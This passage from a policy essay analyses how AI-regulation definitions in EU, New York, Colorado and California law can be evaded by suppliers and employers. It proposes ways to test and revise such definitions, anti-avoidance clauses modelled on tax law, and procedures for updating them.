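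California has two sets of rules, and they point in opposite directions. The state's privacy agency covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which it defines as making a decision without human involvement. Earlier drafts also covered tools that were a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that in 2025. Under the final rules, a person is involved only if that person meets three requirements:

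- knows how to interpret the tool's output
- reviews the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to change the decision

Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

By contrast, the rules of the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision "or facilitates human decision making" about one. They apply existing discrimination law to such tools and require employers to keep records for four years. They exclude spreadsheets, calculators, word processors and similar software, unless the software itself makes the decision.

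### What employers did under Local Law 144

New York has used such wording the longest. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found that 18 employers (under 5 percent) had published audits and 13 had posted notices telling candidates about a tool.

The paper's title refers to a problem in interpreting that number. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have concluded that its software does not substantially assist anyone. Someone outside the company cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American practice treats a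 figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Most tools may be fair, but the published figures would look the same if employers who saw a bad result then decided that the law did not cover them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's hotline with questions about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

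Both studies show that few employers complied visibly, but neither isolates the effect of the wording. Weak enforcement may also explain the low compliance, since fines start at no more than $500 and applicants seldom know that software ranked them, which gives them little basis for a complaint. The city may soon provide better evidence because its enforcement is getting tougher in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) credits Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner this year, with a more aggressive approach backed by more money and staff. If many more audits appear once the department starts checking, weak enforcement was the main problem, but if employers answer that the recruiter makes the decision, the main problem was the law's definition.

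### How companies classify their own systems

The closest European evidence predates the final version of the filter. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organization that helps companies adopt AI, assessed 106 business systems under the drafts of the AI Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk, 42 percent not high-risk and 40 percent unclear. Employment was among the areas with many unclear cases. In an earlier survey by appliedAI and other AI associations, a third of 113 European AI start-ups expected their systems to count as high-risk, compared with the 5 to 15 percent the Commission had assumed.

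These figures measure opinion about a draft, and start-ups complaining about a law may overstate its reach. The 40 percent is still a useful warning, because under Article 6(3) the provider decides the unclear cases and saves money by deciding that its system is exempt. New guidelines should reduce the number of unclear cases, at least for recruitment, where the examples are detailed.

### The 500 applications under each text

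Each law gives an answer for the tool that ranks 500 applications for a recruiter who reads 20.

| Text | Is the ranking tool covered? | What the supplier or employer would argue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Yes. It ranks candidates, and it profiles them | Very little |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Probably, because the employer relied solely on the ranking to set aside 480 people | The decision is the hiring, and the recruiter weighed other things |
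| Colorado, 2024 Act (never in force) | Yes, because the ranking could alter the outcome | Very little |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | Probably, if the ranking materially influences who gets the job | The recruiter was free to read further down |
| California privacy rules | Probably for the 480, but not for the 20 | The recruiter saw the whole list and could have changed it |
| California civil rights rules | Yes, because the tool facilitates the decision | Very little |

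The Commission's draft describes almost exactly this tool, a system that produces a "top 5" for recruiters who are free to override it, and classifies it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input. Elsewhere it accepts that a system need only "appreciably" influence the process.

In California, the result depends on how the recruiter handles the 480 applicants. If she never opens their applications, she has not reviewed the relevant information, so the software rejected them without human involvement. If she opens each one for ten seconds, she spends 80 minutes, and her employer will claim that she was involved. The agency would then have to show that ten seconds was not a review. The rule at least requires the employer to pay for those 80 minutes, which is more than the other influence tests require.

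An inspector could also measure the influence, though none of the six texts requires this. She could pick 20 of the 480 applications at random and ask the recruiter to read them without seeing their ranks. If the recruiter would have invited three of the 20 to an interview, about 72 of the 480 were good enough and lost their chance because of the software. With so small a sample, the true number could easily be half or twice that, but even a rough figure would refute the claim that the tool only put the files in order.

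### Which wording leaks least

There is a good case for some exemption. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000. An interview scheduler might sell for a small fraction of that price but require much the same paperwork. Its supplier would leave the market or pass on the cost, and applicants would be no safer. Inspectors who had to supervise thousands of schedulers would also have less time for tools that rank applicants. If every recruitment tool counted as high-risk, suppliers would have less reason to build tools that leave the judgment to a person.

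An exemption that describes the tool's task and output works best in this case. Tests of influence depend on how each customer works. The supplier of the ranking tool cannot know before selling it whether recruiters will read 20 applications or all 500, and the applicants never find out. But anyone who looks at the tool's screen can see whether it ranks people. Among the existing texts, the EU's filter is the hardest to evade on paper, mainly because its profiling rule depends on what the software evaluates. New York's is the easiest to evade, because an employer can avoid the law by adjusting a percentage.

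The EU version still has two faults. It relies on the provider's own judgment about vague words such as "preparatory", and since the 2026 amendments it hides the provider's reasons from the public. A drafter could replace the vague words with a short list:

"The duties for listed uses do not apply to a system that does only the following:

1. converts or files documents, or finds exact duplicates
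2. arranges appointments or sends standard messages
3. finds documents by criteria that the user has chosen, and shows them in an order that the user has chosen
4. checks a stated fact against an official register, if a person investigates every negative result before anyone acts on it.

This exemption never covers a system that scores, labels or recommends people, or that itself selects which applications a person will see, even if someone reviews the result. Before selling a system under the exemption, the provider must publish which task it relies on to qualify and why.

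The scheduler, the acknowledgment emails and the bar-membership check stay exempt, but the ranking tool does not. The résumé database is exempt if it lists applicants by date or alphabetically, and covered if it sorts them by relevance. Covering relevance sorting will annoy people, because most search software does it. A legislature that finds the full high-risk duties too heavy for a search box could follow Colorado's new approach and require only notice, records and a human review on request, which would also reduce the pressure for exemptions.

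The list is less flexible than the EU's four conditions, and its third item is open to abuse. A supplier could give the recruiter 200 weighted keywords, all preselected, and then claim that she chose the criteria herself.

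## Testing a draft definition for ways around it

Once a law is in force, suppliers' lawyers will look for designs that fall outside it. A drafter can do the same search while the wording can still change. This takes a list of systems and two people to argue over whether the definition covers each one.

1. Write down the effect the law should govern, in one sentence that names no technology.
2. Collect systems that produce this effect by different means, varying the technique, the data and the business arrangement.
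3. Collect harmless systems that resemble them.
4. Apply the draft to every system, with one person arguing for the supplier and the other for the regulator. If they cannot agree, count an error, because the supplier will act on the reading that suits it.
5. Count the misses (harmful systems outside the draft) and the wrong catches (harmless systems inside it).
6. Revise the draft and run it on every system again, since a repair for one system often breaks the result for another.
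7. Ask engineers who had no part in the drafting to design something that escapes the text. Add their designs to the list and start again.

### Ten systems and two drafts

For the shop's camera, the effect might be: "Somebody uses software to pick out a particular person in a place open to the public, and can then stop or follow that person."

Draft A, which resembles the AI Act's definition of remote biometric identification, covers "any AI system that identifies people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database." Draft B defines its target by function and covers "any software that compares people in a place open to the public with stored records in order to pick out particular people, whatever data it uses."

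| System | Should the law cover it? | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling camera that matches faces with a list of banned customers | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Ceiling camera that matches people's walk with the same list | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Ceiling camera that looks for a listed coat and backpack | Yes | Missed | Covered |
| Sensors that look for listed phones | Yes | Missed | Covered |
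| Face matcher that runs on hand-written measurements | Yes | Missed | Covered |
| Entrance gate where visitors face a camera, which checks them against the list | Yes | Missed | Covered |
| Search of last week's recordings for one man's face | Yes | Covered | Missed |
| Phone that unlocks for its owner's face on a bus | No | Left out | Wrongly covered |
| Thermal sensor that reports free train seats | No | Left out | Left out |
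| Photo app that names friends in holiday pictures | No | Wrongly covered | Left out |
| Misses, out of 7 | | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong catches, out of 3 | | 1 | 1 |

Draft A does not cover the coat or the phones because they are not biometric data. Veritone Track stays outside many face recognition laws for the same reason. Draft A does not cover the gate because visitors take an active part. It does not cover the hand-written face matcher because the AI Act's definition of AI excludes systems based only on rules written by people. However, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) reports a scholar's argument that, given the Act's purpose, complex rule-based systems should still count because they can be just as opaque. Draft A wrongly covers the photo app because the friends in the pictures take no part in the naming.

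Draft B misses the search of old recordings because the man has left by the time the software looks for him. Changing "people in a place" to "people who are or were in a place" fixes this, but the definition then also covers the holiday pictures. Adding an exception for purely personal use, like the one in the GDPR, excludes both the photo app and the phone. With both changes, Draft B classifies all ten systems correctly.

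That result proves little, because the same ten systems guided the revision. Engineers who train models avoid this problem by keeping some data back for a final test, and a drafter can likewise ask a colleague to collect five more systems and reveal them only at the end. One might be a metro gate that opens for passengers who have registered their faces instead of buying tickets. Revised Draft B wrongly covers it. Exempting any system whose records contain only volunteers would fix this, but it would also exempt a more harmful system, the "smart corridor" discussed below.

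The counts also give every system equal weight. A photo app may have more users than the other nine systems combined, so the drafter should record roughly how many people each error affects.

### The VADER framework

Computer scientists have built a similar test for definitions of AI, called VADER (loosely, "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation"). *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) assembles 41 examples. Thirteen are techniques that only AI systems use, such as supervised learning and language models. Twenty come from the rest of computing, including compilers and databases, and eight come from other fields, including the thermostat and the steam engine governor.

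In the paper's revised version, a good definition has to satisfy six premises:

1. It favors no technology or sector, and names nothing that may become obsolete.
2. Its technical terms are unambiguous.
3. It avoids subjective ideas such as cognition.
4. It excludes work from fields outside computing.
5. It excludes computing that is not AI.
6. It includes all AI techniques.

*How VADER is your AI?* (2024) grades six definitions of AI, and none of them passes. The paper grades a definition "critical risk" if it breaks premise 1, 4 or 5, and "revision needed" if it breaks only other premises. The AI Act's definition does best, with "revision needed", because its recital names only two families of AI techniques. Two versions of the OECD definition and the definitions in bills from the United States, Britain and Brazil all get "critical risk".

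The framework measures how well a definition separates AI from everything else, but a law usually needs to separate harmful systems from harmless ones. Under the framework, a definition should exclude logistic regression. A definition written to cover lenders that score borrowers by regression would therefore get the worst grade, as would one that covered thermostats by accident. Excess breadth also lowers the grade more than gaps do, since a definition that omits half of all AI techniques needs only "revision". A drafter worried about evasion would penalize gaps more than breadth.

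VADER's usual remedy for an overbroad definition is a list of techniques that only AI uses. Brazil's original bill contained a list of techniques and got a milder grade than the version the Senate approved without one, which was graded "critical risk". But any such list becomes outdated, which conflicts with the framework's own first premise. The American Algorithmic Accountability Act covers any computation whose result is a basis for a decision, and VADER gives it the worst grade. Yet according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, definitions of this kind needed no update after ChatGPT appeared, while the OECD had to revise its own.

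VADER still gives drafters a useful example of a fixed, public set of test cases, which critics can rerun and dispute case by case. For most laws, drafters should sort the cases by harm.

### Rules against evasion in and around the AI Act

The AI Act has a few rules against specific workarounds, and the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines on high-risk systems add others.

The Act bans the police from using remote biometric identification in real time in public places, apart from a few purposes such as finding victims of certain serious crimes, but classes identification after the event only as high-risk. A police force could try to avoid the ban by holding each video frame for a minute before comparing it. Article 3(42) counts "limited short delays" as real time, expressly to stop circumvention.

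The Act doesn't say how many minutes make a delay significant. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission suggests that a delay is significant, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. By that test, a ten-minute delay would be significant at a pedestrian crossing but not in an airport lounge. Police could wait ten minutes after a man used the crossing, run the search, and still send a car after him three streets away. A drafter could close that gap by defining a real-time search as one whose result arrives soon enough to help officers intercept the person.

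Under its rule on split systems, the European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if together they influence a decision about someone. This includes AI agents that pass work to each other. Suppose one module turns résumés into a table, another scores each applicant's skills, and a third sorts the scores. The first module would be exempt on its own, but it loses the exemption as part of the ranking tool. The Commission makes an exception for procedural parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed the assessment of individual cases. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this as leaving some room to exclude such parts, particularly if a company puts them into service independently.

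That leeway matters most when unrelated companies sell the three modules and the employer connects them, because no supplier then intends its product for recruitment. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would therefore have to document and test software whose workings it has never seen. On paper, someone is always responsible, but a small employer may not know that it has these duties.

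The draft guidelines also limit the effect of disclaimers. The European Commission would look at instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. If a company advertised a "talent assistant" with pictures of ranked applicants but forbade its use for recruitment in the terms of service, the Commission would disregard the prohibition. It would also treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude those uses.

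A supplier that consistently describes its product as "document comparison" and excludes recruitment as a use seems to have done what the Commission wants, even if most of its customers are recruiters. The test would be harder to get around if it also counted the supplier's sales records as evidence of purpose.

Several entries on the high-risk list cover tools that public authorities use, or that others use "on behalf of" an authority. The phrase covers a contractor to whom the police delegate work and a company that the police ask to help in a specific case. It does not cover a company acting voluntarily or to meet its own legal duties. The Commission's example is an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to. Police could therefore stop buying a tool and rely on tips from companies that run it. To prevent this, a drafter can extend the duty to any authority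 that regularly receives the results.

The broadest safeguard is Article 80, which lets authorities reclassify a system that its provider has wrongly exempted. They can fine the provider for the misclassification if it meant to circumvent the rules, but this requires evidence of motive. A provider with a plausible legal memo will say it made an honest mistake.

None of these rules helps with the hand-written face matcher in the table, because they all apply only to AI systems and the matcher is not one.

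### The stadium gate and the smart corridor

In the Commission's draft, the stadium entrance that checks for banned fans does not count as "remote" identification under the AI Act, because visitors take an active part by stepping in front of the camera. The draft treats two other systems the same way. The first is a "smart corridor" that films people from several angles as they walk to a concert or public event and compares them with those who have registered. Registered visitors enter without stopping, and staff or automatic doors turn away the rest. In the second, a public authority fences off part of a city square for a major event and checks everyone who enters against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. Signs announce the check, and each visitor stands in a marked zone and faces the sensor.

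A system can leave the high-risk category for remote identification only if people consciously present themselves to the sensor, but a designer can arrange that at little expense. A shop with a ceiling camera could move it to a narrow entrance, paint a square on the floor, and open the door only when somebody stands there and looks up. The watchlist, software, guard and number of faces scanned would stay the same, but the system would no longer be in the high-risk category. Data protection law would still apply.

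The consequences are greater for the police, because the ban on real-time identification also covers only remote systems. On the Commission's reading, neither the ban nor the high-risk entry for remote identification applies to the fenced square, however many people enter it. If the police put the same cameras on lampposts, they would need to qualify for one of the ban's exceptions.

The Act gives this reading some support. Its definition includes the words "without their active involvement", so participation has to make some difference. People who must face a sensor at least know about it and can walk away, and a gate that takes one person at a time cannot search a whole crowd. But someone who lives on the square or wants to join a protest there gives up much more by walking away than someone who wanted to see a football match. The Commission does not make choice part of the test. It even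 counts a suspect as actively involved when police photograph him in custody and search a database for his face.

Two other examples in the draft make the definition's boundary unclear. In the smart corridor, the visitors who "actively participate" are those who registered, but the software also scans unregistered people, who have not volunteered and whom the guards remove. In an example about borders, a traveller faces a camera so that software can compare her with her passport photograph. If the software also checks her against a criminal database, the Commission calls that remote identification, although she stands in front of the sensor just as the visitor to the square does. The best explanation is that she agreed to the passport check but not to the database check. If so, a designer could avoid the definition by adding a line about the database check to the sign.

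A drafter could replace the test of participation with one of choice: "A person takes an active part only if that person asked to be in the records used for the comparison, or can enter by a convenient route without it." The law would then exclude phone unlocking, and also the metro gate as long as ordinary tickets still work. It would cover the stadium and the square, and the corridor unless the organizers also provide an ordinary door. Some venues will complain about the cost of a second entrance, and the word "convenient" will cause disputes, though an inspector can at least compare waiting times at the two entrances.

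### What tax law offers

The rules above each answer a trick that somebody foresaw. Tax law also has general rules for tricks that nobody foresaw. Under the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016, member states must ignore an arrangement when they calculate a company's tax if all of the following are true:

1. One of its main purposes is to obtain a tax advantage.
2. That advantage defeats the object or purpose of the tax law.
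3. The arrangement is not genuine, meaning that the company had no valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, sets a higher bar for the tax authority. It applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". If sensible people could disagree about whether a scheme was reasonable, the taxpayer wins. The authority has the burden of proof and must consult an independent panel, whose opinion the courts must take into account. If the authority succeeds, it adjusts the tax to a just and reasonable amount.

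For AI, a clause of this kind would work best against contrived designs. Aereo's thousands of tiny antennas made little engineering sense apart from copyright law, and a court applying a general clause could have said so without comparing Aereo to a cable company. The clause would work badly against the lender that replaces its boosted trees with a regression to escape the AI Act, because a regression is easier to explain to customers and the lender therefore has a genuine commercial reason for the switch.

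Legislatures sometimes want people to avoid a law's duties. A shop that gives up its watchlist avoids the rules on watchlists, and nobody should object. A general anti-avoidance clause for AI therefore has to depend on whether the regulated effect remains after the change. A drafter who has written the effect down can state that test precisely.

The drawback is uncertainty, because a supplier can read every word of a definition, conclude that its product is outside it, and still lose if challenged. Large companies can pay for advice about that risk, but a small one may abandon a harmless design because it looks too much like a regulated one. Britain's panel reduces the problem over time by publishing its opinions, so advisers can learn what the rule covers.

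Fines make the uncertainty harder to justify. In *Halifax* (2006), a value-added tax case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a finding of abuse should lead to repayment rather than a penalty, because a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Repayment works in tax because the authority can calculate what the company would have owed. AI law has no exact equivalent, since a shop cannot now notify the customers it scanned last year. The closest remedy is an order to comply from now on.

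But if the worst outcome is such an order, a company loses nothing by trying. Britain ran into this problem and in 2016 added a penalty of 60 percent of the tax at stake. A clause for AI could take a middle course:

"If an arrangement has substantially the same effect on people as a system covered by this Act, and one of its main purposes is to avoid the Act, the regulator may order its supplier and operator to treat it as covered. The regulator must first obtain and publish an independent panel's opinion. The regulator may fine them only for conduct after the order, or for copying an arrangement on which the panel had already published an adverse opinion."

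Only the first company to invent a trick would escape a fine. The clause would still miss the lender if it could show that the law played no major part in its choice of regression, so the definition itself has to cover that method.

### Who should be able to update the definition

Even a well-tested definition will need changes, and the EU's experience shows how much the speed depends on who makes them.

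| What has to change | Who can change it in the EU | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an AI system, or the list of bans | The Parliament and the Council, by a new law | The Act took from April 2021 to July 2024 |
| The list of high-risk uses, or the conditions of the filter | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by three more | At least several months |
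| The guidelines | The Commission | Drafts on high-risk systems came three and a half months late |

Legislation can be faster if a suitable bill is already moving, though nobody can count on there being one. The ban on systems that fake intimate images entered the negotiations in March 2026 and applied from December 2.

The Commission must review the high-risk list every year, but it can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. Searching for people by their coats is hard to fit into the "biometrics" area, so adding it there would probably take a new law. Guidelines are not subject to these limits, but they cannot extend the Act, and they can be slow, as with the late drafts on high-risk systems.

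Definitions that refer to technical standards can be slower still. The European Parliament's research service notes that Europe's standards bodies missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026, the bodies had published one of those standards.

In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the same decision, Congress may still expressly authorize an agency to give meaning to a term. Adams and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies and have to get them right in the text. A drafter who wants an agency to keep a definition current has to write that power and its limits into the statute.

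A workable division would leave the statement of the effect, the bans and the maximum fines to the legislature. The regulator would keep a schedule of covered systems and thresholds, and also the set of test systems. An update could go as follows:

1. Anyone may send the regulator a system that produces the effect but escapes the definition.
2. Within 30 days, the regulator runs the definition on it and publishes the result.
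3. If the definition misses the system, the regulator proposes an amendment, publishes the misses and wrong catches before and after, and takes comments for 60 days.
4. The amendment takes effect unless the legislature objects within 90 days.

That makes 180 days from complaint to rule. In urgent cases, the regulator could add a system immediately for up to twelve months. British ministers have had a similar power over drugs since 2011, and can ban a new substance for up to a year while their advisers study it. Operators should get time to adapt systems they already use, and no one should be fined for what they did before an update.

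Companies will object that an official could extend a law with heavy penalties to products that were lawful when they were built. The published counts help because a company can use them to show that an amendment catches harmless systems, and the legislature can block it. The opposite danger, which gets less attention, is that a government that dislikes the law could use the same quick procedure to empty the schedule. The AI Act guards against this in part by barring the Commission from changing the filter's conditions in ways that lower the overall level of protection. A drafter could go further and let the regulator add systems by the quick procedure but require a vote of the legislature to remove one.
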